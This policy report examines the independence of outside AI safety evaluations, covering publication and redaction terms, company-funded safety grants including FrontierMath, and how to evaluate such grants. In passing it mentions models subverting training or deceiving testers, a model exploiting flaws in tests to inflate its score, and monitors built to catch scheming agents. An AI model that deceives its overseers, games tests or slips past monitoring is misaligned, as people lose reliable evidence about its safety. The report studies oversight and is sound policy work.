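An evaluator can also agree from the start to publish very little. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, and Google kept the model's parameters hidden from AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI then gave its report to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. The audit was partly a trial of the method, and its quantitative part was small, so a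 score might not have meant much. Still, the public learnt nothing about Gemini's safety from a test over which AVERI had unusually strong control.

### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Dario Amodei promised to bring evaluators into Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

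The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. To prevent leaks, the two sides discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open that the claim was accurate for some of them. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the evaluators learn how its models operate and build a working relationship.

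The distinction makes some sense, because a newcomer is more likely to misread the evidence or mishandle a secret. But it gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators the public knows least about. It also gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable until Anthropic trusts it. Accenture, whose work for Anthropic began with the September announcement, may count as a new evaluator. Anthropic said then that the two companies were still working out how Accenture would report its findings.

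OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. At least one evaluation, the monitoring exercise, did not follow this practice. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The exercise began in July, before the September promises, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

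Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly put such terms in their contracts. If the contract defines "confidential" as everything that is not already public, the evaluator needs permission to publish almost any evidence it gathered inside the company, even if it is free to state its conclusions.

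In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI described fairly restrictive publication terms. Evaluators could publish freely on tests they ran independently on a released model. Results from testing before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI made the final decision on which extracts appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models.

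### Publication terms in the November pilots

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its pilot at OpenAI. One will cover whether training gave models an incentive for subversion, and the other will cover tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Each will state Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess.

Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

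Apollo has the right to tell readers when a conclusion rests on evidence they cannot see, and it doesn't have to prove a bad motive to do so. This is useful because Apollo may be unable to tell whether OpenAI removed a passage to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent a definitive finding. The public will therefore already know a possible reason if the pilot is inconclusive.

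Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Either OpenAI must formally attest that the information is true or Apollo must establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for two weeks, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records. If the records were unavailable, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

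The rule is defensible, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. However, a company will more readily attest to facts that make it look good, so the attested facts in a report may give a flattering picture even if each is true. A request for an attestation may also expose the employee, because OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can speak to and could often guess who knew about the gap. Staff have reason to worry about this, because OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. Apollo could protect them by requesting attestations on many subjects at once, including some nobody had mentioned.

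Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment tests, with two restrictions. OpenAI receives the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

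The second restriction could hide more than the redactions do. If an internal-only model deceives its testers far more often than the released models, the public report will contain only the released models' better results. The Safety and Security Committee should learn of the problem from the complete findings, but customers, regulators and researchers elsewhere may not.

Both evaluators say OpenAI can "request" redactions, which leaves it unclear whether they can refuse. Transluce's disputes over redactions and access go through the same appeal process, which has no outside arbitrator. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. In computer security, the term means a wait between telling a company about a flaw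 and publishing it.

| Evaluation | Company's power over publication | What the evaluator could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Redaction and a general veto | That the review was under way, and whether Anthropic redacted anything |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Approval of each company's non-public information, but not of the final text | Its general process, but not whether a company had withdrawn |
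| Monitoring exercise at OpenAI (The Straits Times) | Broad public summary only, with redactions | That OpenAI had a right to redact, but not independently whether it used it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information; attestation of what employees say | Conditions and limits of the work, effects of redactions, refused attestations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Access requested and refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

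### How METR judges redactions

An evaluator who has read the full text can judge the redactions on readers' behalf. METR uses four criteria to assess redactions in Anthropic's reports. Scope is the general nature and extent of what Anthropic removed. Justification is whether METR agrees with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions. The balancing test weighs Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Materiality is whether any redaction matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

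Anthropic redacted five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR thought the intellectual property label was appropriate overall, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. For the fifth passage, METR would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security".

METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also said Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

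Commercial sensitivity is a much looser reason for secrecy than intellectual property. A training method is intellectual property whether or not it makes the company look good, whereas news that a model behaves badly is commercially sensitive because it is bad. METR found no sign that Anthropic had misused the label here, but a contract that allowed redaction for commercial sensitivity alone would give a company an excuse to remove almost any unwelcome result.

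The materiality criterion also concerns only METR's disagreements with Anthropic, so a redaction could pass even if the hidden passage were the main reason METR agreed with a claim. METR partly addresses this gap by stating separately that the redactions had little influence on its overall conclusions.

A larger gap is that the four criteria apply only to passages Anthropic wrote and then removed, so a company that wants to avoid a visible redaction can leave the information out of its draft. METR learnt things in private correspondence that never appeared in any version of the report, and it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each of them. METR's review did make some of them public. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR reported that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had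 checked those by hand, which largely reassured METR.

METR's review also went through Anthropic's publication process. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It disclosed the rewording and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the information it left out.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR settled the use of confidential evidence earlier. Each company approved its non-public information for release before METR wrote the public report, so it could not bargain over the sentences in which that information appeared. However, a company may be able to tell from METR's private report to it which facts count against it, and withhold them. Each company could also still leave the project without public notice at that point, which gave METR a reason not to press too hard for a damaging fact.

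### What readers can infer from a redaction

A redaction can be evidence about the claim it affects, because a company may be more likely to remove a passage that undermines its case. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's safety claim is false, and that the company redacts the key evidence 80% of the time when the claim is false and 20% of the time when it is true.

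Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be false and 900 true. The company would redact the evidence for 80 of the false claims and 180 of the true ones. Of the 260 claims with redactions, 80 are false, so a reader who sees a redaction should raise the chance that the claim is false from 10% to about 31%:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

Of the 740 claims without redactions, 20 are false, or just under 3%. If the evaluator is not allowed to disclose redactions, as in the OpenAI monitoring exercise, readers cannot tell which claims have redactions and have to treat every claim as 10% likely to be false.

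Now suppose that an evaluator reads the missing passages and reports whether they give a reason to doubt the claim. The evaluator reports no such reason for 90% of the true claims and, by mistake or out of caution, for 20% of the false ones. That is 162 true claims and 16 false ones, so the chance that such a claim is false falls to 9%, which almost exactly cancels the increase in that chance caused by the redaction. If the evaluator does report a reason for doubt, as happens with 64 false claims and 18 true ones, the chance rises to 78%.

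The value of the statement depends on the evaluator's independence. If an evaluator who hopes for another invitation gives reassurance for 60% of the false claims, that reassurance lowers the chance that a claim is false only to about 23%. The evaluator also has to state whether the hidden evidence strongly supports the claim or undermines it, because "This redaction is material" could mean either.

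A redaction is suspicious only because the company redacts more often when it has something to hide. If it redacted 20% of the time whether or not it had something to hide, the chance that it was hiding something would still be 10% after a redaction. A company can move towards this by deciding which kinds of information are confidential before anyone knows the results, and by having people with no stake in the finding decide whether to redact each passage.

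### A minimum publication clause

An agreement that protected the company's secrets without letting it hide bad results might contain these terms:

1. The evaluator decides the conclusions and the wording. The company has a fixed time to comment, perhaps ten business days, after which the evaluator may publish.
2. The company may redact only trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, and personal information. The report marks each redaction and gives the reason for it.
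3. The evaluator may always disclose which claims it examined, what access the company refused, which attestations it declined to give, and whether the redacted evidence supports or weakens each conclusion.
4. Any longer delay needs a specific reason, such as a flaw that the company has not yet fixed, and ends on a set date.
5. A body with power to act receives the full report. If the evaluation ends early, the evaluator may say so.

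Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes public reports built around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. If the company and the evaluator announce those claims at the start, suppressed findings are easier to notice. For example, if they announce four claims and the report covers three, readers can see that one is missing.

The report also has to describe the method well enough for others to interpret the result. OpenAI recommends stating the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the time and computing power allowed, how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, and the checks on whether the result is valid. These checks can change a result greatly. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When it stopped counting successes the model achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate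 fell to about six hours. OpenAI's list is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", so a company could still cite confidentiality to withhold a check that readers need.

Evaluators and companies still disagree about parts of such a clause. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports conflicts with the first term and with the evaluators' open letter, in which they demand full editorial control. As a compromise, Anthropic could check a new evaluator's report for errors and secrets but have no power over its conclusions.

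Companies and evaluators also have no agreed way to settle a disputed redaction. Companies don't want an outsider to decide what counts as a trade secret, because publication cannot be undone. Evaluators have good reason not to want the company to decide, because it is a party to the dispute. Before the evaluation begins, both sides could accept an arbitrator, bound to secrecy, who could read any disputed passage and decide within a few days.

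Unreleased models may be the hardest case. Results about them can reveal a company's plans to competitors, which explains OpenAI's restriction on Transluce. But a company's own staff and systems may depend on such a model for months before the public sees it. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew public conclusions about the internal models of four companies together, which made it harder to trace a finding to any one of them. An evaluator working inside a single company cannot hide which company its findings concern, but its contract could let it publish when the company releases the model, or after six months if the model is still unreleased.

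## How company-funded safety grants work and where the funder has influence

When AI companies pay for outside safety research, their influence can begin with the choice of questions. The money reaches researchers in three main ways. Companies can contribute to a government-led fund, such as the Alignment Project, which is led by the UK AI Security Institute. They can also pool their money with philanthropists in a fund managed by their own industry body, as four companies do in the AI Safety Fund. Finally, a company can pay researchers directly through a grant, fellowship or commission, in which case it alone picks the recipients and sets the terms.

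The Alignment Project began with just over £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI later contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). That is roughly a fifth of the project's £27 million total. The average grant is about £450,000.

The AI Safety Fund was set up in late 2023 and has had over $10 million in funding. Its corporate donors are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its philanthropic donors include Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, then took over. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 new grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from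 over 100 proposals.

In a well-documented case of direct funding, OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A commission gives a company more control than an ordinary grant because the company usually owns what it ordered.

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards | 60 grants, normally £50,000 to £1 million each | 11 grants in the latest round | 300 problems, followed by a harder set |
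| Selection | Institute staff, then an independent panel and a board; each funder may also score applications | From over 100 proposals; the Forum has managed the fund since Meridian wound down | OpenAI agreed to fund Epoch after Epoch approached it and others |
| Conflict rules | The institute considers conflicts from the first stage; government-funded grantees must manage their own | – | Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly |
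| Access offered | Computing power, credits for querying models, expert advice | – | Technical expertise from OpenAI |
| Ownership | The grantee owns the results; the project may use them | – | OpenAI owns the problems |
| Publication | Any limits depend on the funder and the project | – | Epoch may publish any model's scores, but not share the problems without permission |

### Choosing the topics

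The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two challenges for applicants to the Alignment Project. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the other is to design systems that don't attempt them. Both are about making models safer, so a study of whether Anthropic followed its own safety policy, or whether companies release models too quickly, would be a poor fit. The institute does accept non-technical proposals that match its priorities.

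It also scores proposals on whether they are "actionable", which includes how well the research fits the needs of industry or regulators. A proposal that would mainly help a regulator could score well, but one to find out whether a popular safety method is a dead end might score lower, even though confirming that it is would be valuable.

Expert advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. At the launch, before OpenAI had contributed any money, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that one of these advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Kolter also heads a university's machine learning department, which is reason enough to ask his advice. But a company can have some influence over a fund's direction through an adviser, whether or not it contributes money.

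The projects the institute highlighted are more varied than the companies' own priorities would suggest. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what happens when designers make a system forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. The method may also speed up training and improve models, so companies could want it for reasons unrelated to safety.

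The AI Safety Fund's recent calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security. An industry body therefore decides what counts as a bottleneck. Its members would probably include slow, unreliable tests, but they are less likely to include their own release schedules.

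### Selecting the researchers

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff called Research Sponsors reviewed the short first-stage applications, and 101 were shortlisted. Each of these applicants then spent three or four weeks working with a Research Sponsor on their proposal's scope, methods and budget. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a board made the funding decisions.

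The sponsors do not sit on the final panel, because they might favour proposals they had helped to write. The rule is sensible, but seven in eight applicants had already dropped out by then. Unsuccessful applicants receive no individual feedback, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the first stage removed proposals because they were weak or because they were unwelcome.

Companies may also influence which projects are funded. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI states that its money did not influence selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects that could be funded. This is plausible, since experts had reviewed the proposals by the time OpenAI joined. Anthropic, however, was a backer from the start, and the guidance doesn't list which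 funders scored applications. The institute could settle the matter by publishing who scored and who funded each grant.

Some of the AI Safety Fund's grantees also evaluate the companies that pay into it. Apollo Research received a grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and it now has staff inside OpenAI. SecureBio, which tested OpenAI's Astra model, received a grant for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Faculty, now part of Accenture, received a grant for automated attacks on biosecurity safeguards and leads Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic. FAR.AI, which stresses that philanthropy keeps it independent, is also a grantee.

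These grants tie an evaluator to a company less closely than a direct contract would, because several companies pay into the fund and none can easily cut off a grantee by itself. However, an evaluator who wants another grant has to apply to a body that represents all four companies, so a harsh report on one of them could still be awkward.

### Access, ownership and publication

Alignment Project grantees can receive cloud computing, credits for querying models, and advice from the institute's researchers. That is enough for many experiments, including some that few universities could afford. But the published offer doesn't include companies' training records, usage logs or unreleased models. A researcher who needed those would have to persuade a company to provide them separately, and the company could refuse even if the grant had been awarded.

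The institute belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which publishes its standard grant agreement. Researchers own what they produce and give the government a permanent, free licence to use it. They can spend the grant on publishing their results, and there is no general requirement to get approval first, but they must keep the government's confidential information secret. They can't spend the grant on lobbying for new laws.

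The agreement covers only projects that the department pays for. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that other funders may set different terms. The Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that restrictions on publication will vary with the funding source and the type of project. The government's terms are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic could demand of a researcher paid from that company's contribution.

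For-profit applicants may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in which case the investor takes a share of the business. An investor in a start-up that sells a safety tool would lose money if a study showed that the tool didn't work. The institute warns that these projects may face extra limits on publishing commercially sensitive information. Such limits could be reasonable for the tool's source code, but the tool's test results ought to be public.

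### Reporting and further money

A funder keeps some influence after awarding a grant. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researcher has reported on agreed milestones. For the projects it funds, DSIT can change the scope or the amount on reasonable notice, while researchers may not change the work themselves. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice.

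DSIT can also refuse to let a researcher accept matching money from another source. This might stop a company from quietly co-funding a government-funded project, or leave the project short of money. The department can withhold payment or demand its money back if a grantee's staff bring it "into disrepute". These terms give power to the government rather than to AI companies, but they could matter to a researcher planning to criticise the institute's own work.

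At the end, each researcher submits a final report, and the project team checks whether the agreed outcomes have been met. The guidance contains no commitment to publish these reports. If a project fails and its researchers don't write a paper about it, other researchers may waste money trying the same thing.

The prospect of another grant can influence researchers more than the terms of their current one. The UK AI Security Institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, though other academic grants should follow. Researchers whose projects end in the meantime may have to seek company funding.

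Small preferences at renewal add up. If a funder supports 50 teams on a topic it likes and 50 on one it finds uncomfortable, and each year renews 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, about 36 teams remain on the first topic and 17 on the second after three renewals. The funder could defend nearly every one of those decisions, and the shift wouldn't require any team to change a result.

### FrontierMath

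FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the problems are secret, because a model that has seen the answers could score well without being able to do the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and that Epoch then approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems.

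Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its o3 model with a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Epoch updated its paper at about the same time to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers still could not have known that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

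That became widely known in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems under non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email about the problems or put them into online editors. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the post as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

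Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who the funder was, or that the funder had access to the data, until around the launch of o3. Epoch later gave a slightly different account, saying the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was allowed to mention a company but not name it. Either way, Epoch could have told the mathematicians more than it did.

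Besiroglu also mentioned two protections: a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, and a holdout set of problems kept from OpenAI so that Epoch could check the company's models independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that his team was still developing the holdout set and had not yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed it was genuine. OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development.

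Several commenters wanted the verbal promise in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

A more fundamental objection was that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the best. If it tested 20 versions on 250 problems and each version had a true success rate of 25%, chance alone would move each score by about 2.7 percentage points. If these chance errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would be about five points above that version's true rate. The real effect would be smaller because versions of one model tend to solve the same problems, but a promise not to train on the problems would not prevent it.

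The holdout set was to have 50 problems, and OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. A set that small can reveal only a large difference in scores. If a model solved 25% of the other 250 problems, it would have to score about 13 points lower on the holdout set before chance became an unlikely explanation. The set could therefore have exposed a model that had memorised the answers, but probably not one whose score was inflated by only five points.

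Other critics cared more about consent. Some mathematicians might have refused to contribute if they had known that OpenAI could use their problems to improve its models. One commenter agreed that Epoch had made a mistake, but argued that the benchmark probably did more good by showing the public how fast AI was improving than any harm it did by helping OpenAI. That may be right, but contributors could have weighed this for themselves if Epoch had told them how OpenAI could use their problems.

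Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they began work, and to disclose both publicly. It concedes in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's exclusive access has reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. It has committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies equitable access, for instance by publishing the problems or letting any company use them for a fee. These commitments address the main faults of the original deal, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

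Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists two further OpenAI projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data, as well as work for Google DeepMind. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. A company that can read the problems and solutions is more likely than its rivals to spot such errors, and may therefore know sooner which low scores to ignore, though none of this suggests that the errors favoured OpenAI.

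### Biased results and biased agendas

The doubt about o3's score was that the result might be biased, meaning wrong or misleading in the funder's favour. A funder can also bias the choice of questions, even if every published answer is correct. If a fund paid for 60 excellent studies of how to monitor AI agents and none of whether companies act on the warnings, nobody could find the bias by checking those 60 studies.

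Most of the evidence on sponsorship does not measure agenda bias. The Cochrane review compared the results of drug trials that researchers had carried out, so it could not measure the effect of leaving other trials unfunded. Replication and holdout sets don't correct agenda bias either. It would be more useful to have several funders with different interests, and to let people without ties to the companies set part of the agenda.

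A fund could also publish the topics of the proposals it rejected. If 10% of applications were about companies' conduct and the fund ignored topic when choosing, the chance that none of 60 grants went to that subject would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about one in 550. Those applications might have been weaker than the others, but such a result would justify asking reviewers for their reasons.

Even this test would miss researchers who never applied. Someone with two good ideas, one about detecting deception and one about whether companies hide safety incidents, will probably send an AI company's fund the first. The fund can therefore end up with a narrow set of topics even if its reviewers treat every proposal fairly and the company neither intends nor notices the narrowing.

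### Work that might not otherwise exist

The main defence of company money is that it pays for research that would otherwise not happen. At the Alignment Project's average grant size, OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 projects. Forty-one shortlisted proposals received nothing, so the fund probably had enough decent projects to spend the money on. FrontierMath was also expensive. A LessWrong commenter roughly estimated that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and Epoch had already approached other funders.

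OpenAI also argues that outside researchers should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, because today's main methods may stop working as AI advances. This is a good reason to fund such research, and an even stronger reason to let someone outside the company choose the projects. OpenAI says others chose the projects supported by its contribution to the Alignment Project. But by funding FrontierMath, OpenAI gained ownership, early access and a say over when the public learnt of its role. Epoch could probably have produced much the same benchmark without granting all these terms, since Besiroglu himself thought it should have negotiated harder.

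The defence is weaker against the worry about agendas, because another dozen projects on topics that companies are happy to fund won't fill the gaps. They could even widen them, because there are few specialists in AI safety, and one who works on a funded project for two years has less time for other research. Research into the companies' own conduct therefore needs some money that companies neither provide nor control. The British government could supply it by adding that subject to its next call for proposals and funding those grants entirely with public money.

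## Designing an evaluation framework for a grant programme

A fund can choose its projects fairly and pay for excellent research without making AI any safer. Another funder might have paid for the same work, or companies might never use the results. To find out whether the grants made a difference, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without them, and much of the best evidence comes from applicants the fund rejected. These applicants are easy to follow if the fund plans for it before awarding the first grant, but hard to trace five years later if it doesn't.

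The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026) is a handbook for British officials planning evaluations. It applies to the Alignment Project because the UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Departments must enter their planned, current and completed evaluations in a central registry, so any evaluation they plan of the Alignment Project should appear there. The AI Safety Fund has no such duty because an industry body runs it, but it could use the same methods. According to the UK Government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026), the May edition is the first update since 2020 and substantially revises the advice on transparency and value for money.

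### Choosing the questions

A process evaluation examines how staff delivered a programme and what they could improve. An impact evaluation estimates what difference the programme made. A value-for-money evaluation weighs the benefits against the costs and considers whether another use of the money would have achieved more. An evaluator usually needs all three. For instance, an impact evaluation would show that no company adopted a grantee's method, but the evaluator might need a process evaluation to learn that the researchers received their computing power eight months late.

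The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has six criteria that evaluators of foreign aid commonly use: relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. They fit research grants fairly well. UK Government guidance recommends grouping the detailed questions under about six or seven main ones, which for an alignment fund could be these:

| Question | Type of evaluation | OECD criterion |
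|---|---|---|
| Did the grants address the most serious risks, including ones that companies would rather not discuss? | Process | Relevance |
| Did the fund duplicate other funders' work? | Process | Coherence |
| Did researchers receive money, computing power and advice on time? | Process | Efficiency |
| Did the projects produce reliable results that someone used? | Impact | Effectiveness |
| What difference did the fund make, including any harm? | Impact | Impact |
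| Did the methods and research teams last after the grants ended? | Impact | Sustainability |
| Would the same money have achieved more elsewhere? | Value for money | Efficiency |

The question about relevance is most likely to reveal a biased agenda. An evaluator who judged the grants only against the fund's own priorities would miss any risk those priorities left out.

Value for money is difficult to judge because nobody can put a reliable price on a slightly lower risk of catastrophe, but an evaluator can still compare what different uses of the money produce. If a hypothetical programme gave £27 million in grants that produced 12 methods that worked when other teams tested them, and four of those would have appeared anyway, each of the eight additional methods would have cost about £3.4 million. With real figures, an evaluator could compare that cost with the cost per method of another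 fund, or of hiring researchers directly.

The evaluation should count applicants' time among the programme's costs. Each shortlisted Alignment Project proposal took three or four weeks of work. If that work took half of one researcher's time, the 41 unsuccessful applicants spent about 72 working weeks in total.

### From grants to lower risk

A theory of change describes how a programme's spending is supposed to produce its intended result, and what has to be true for each step to work. The UK AI Security Institute had its shortlisted applicants refine one for their own projects. A fund also needs one for its grants as a whole.

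For an alignment fund, the main route has five steps. Each step needs an indicator, and some of the most convenient indicators are easy to game.

| Step | Good indicator | Indicator that people can game |
|---|---|---|
| The grant pays for research that would not otherwise happen | How many rejected proposals go ahead anyway within two years | Number of applications |
| The research produces a reliable result | Whether a team the evaluator chooses can repeat it on a newer model | Papers and citations |
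| A company adopts the resulting method | The share of relevant models or sessions on which the method runs | A letter of support from the company |
| The company acts on what the method reveals | Decisions that changed because of it, such as a delayed release | Number of alerts |
| The risk falls | How often planted dangerous behaviour gets past all the safeguards | The company's own risk rating |

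Counts of applications, papers, letters of support and monitoring alerts are weak indicators because they can rise without any improvement in safety. A fund can attract more applications by advertising, and a researcher can split one result into three papers. A company can write a letter of support without using the funded method, or produce more alerts by making its monitor oversensitive. Better indicators cost more to measure and also have weaknesses. For example, evaluators can plant misbehaviour to test how often a monitor catches it, but planted misbehaviour may be easier to catch than misbehaviour that arises on its own.

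A fund can do well at most steps and still achieve little. In a hypothetical example, a fund supports 60 projects, 24 of which would not otherwise have happened. Eight of those 24 produce a reliable method, companies adopt two of the methods, and one changes a decision. That change could justify the fund if it prevented a disaster. But an evaluator who stopped at counting reliable methods would report eight successes without knowing whether anyone had used them.

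A grant can also lower risk by other routes. A regulator might use the research to write a better rule, or a grantee might train students who later work on safety. The theory of change should list the routes the fund is counting on, so that nobody can invent one afterwards to explain a disappointing result.

The UK Government also suggests a negative version of the theory, which sets out why each step might fail. For an alignment fund, this should include ways the fund could make things worse. A new training method might make models more capable as well as safer, or a company might rely on a weak monitor and release a model it would otherwise have held back.

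### Papers and citations

Research funders often count papers and citations because both are easy to collect and compare, but neither shows that risk has fallen. A citation shows only that another author thought a paper worth mentioning, perhaps as an example of a mistake. A popular paper on how to break a model's safeguards may help attackers before companies fix the weakness. A study showing that a common safety method doesn't work may keep companies from relying on it but attract few citations because researchers move on.

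The number of papers can rise while average citations fall. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) examines education research funded by the US National Science Foundation. In all four divisions studied, researchers published more after receiving grants, but their work did not appear in more highly cited journals. There was strong evidence that average citations per paper fell in three of the divisions. A funder could have judged the grants a success by counting papers or a disappointment by averaging citations, but neither figure would have measured whether pupils learnt more.

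Papers are still useful evidence that researchers finished something, and an evaluator needs them to check the methods. For alignment grants, the evaluator could ask specialists with no ties to the fund to read a random sample of papers and judge whether the results are sound and who could use them. They should also read papers by rejected applicants, without being told which researchers received grants.

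### Checking that a company has adopted a method

A company that contributes to a fund has reason to exaggerate how much it uses the results. If it says it uses a grantee's monitor to detect when AI agents hide their actions, an evaluator with access to internal data can check the claim in stages.

The company's code history should show when engineers added the monitor and whether they had already built something similar. System settings and logs should show which sessions it covers, because a safeguard can exist without running everywhere, as with the classifiers that Anthropic left off its contractors' platforms. Records of alerts should show whether staff investigated and what they did next.

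The evaluator then has to find out what the new monitor adds to the company's older ones. They can run all the monitors on the same random sample of past sessions, with some known failures mixed in, and count what only the new one catches. If the new monitor runs on 40% of agent sessions, catches 30% of the dangerous actions that the older monitors miss there, and staff act in time on half of those alerts, it will prevent about 6% of the dangerous actions that would otherwise get through. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions. The company could truthfully announce that it had adopted the monitor, but that wouldn't show how many dangerous actions the monitor prevents.

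Most grantees have no access to such records and no bargaining power to demand them, but the fund can make access part of the agreement when it accepts the company's money.

### The baseline and the data plan

A baseline records the situation before the grants begin. It should include applicants' earlier publications, research topics, other funding and access to computing power. It should also include the existing safety methods of the companies expected to use the research, because a company could otherwise later present an old practice as a result of the fund.

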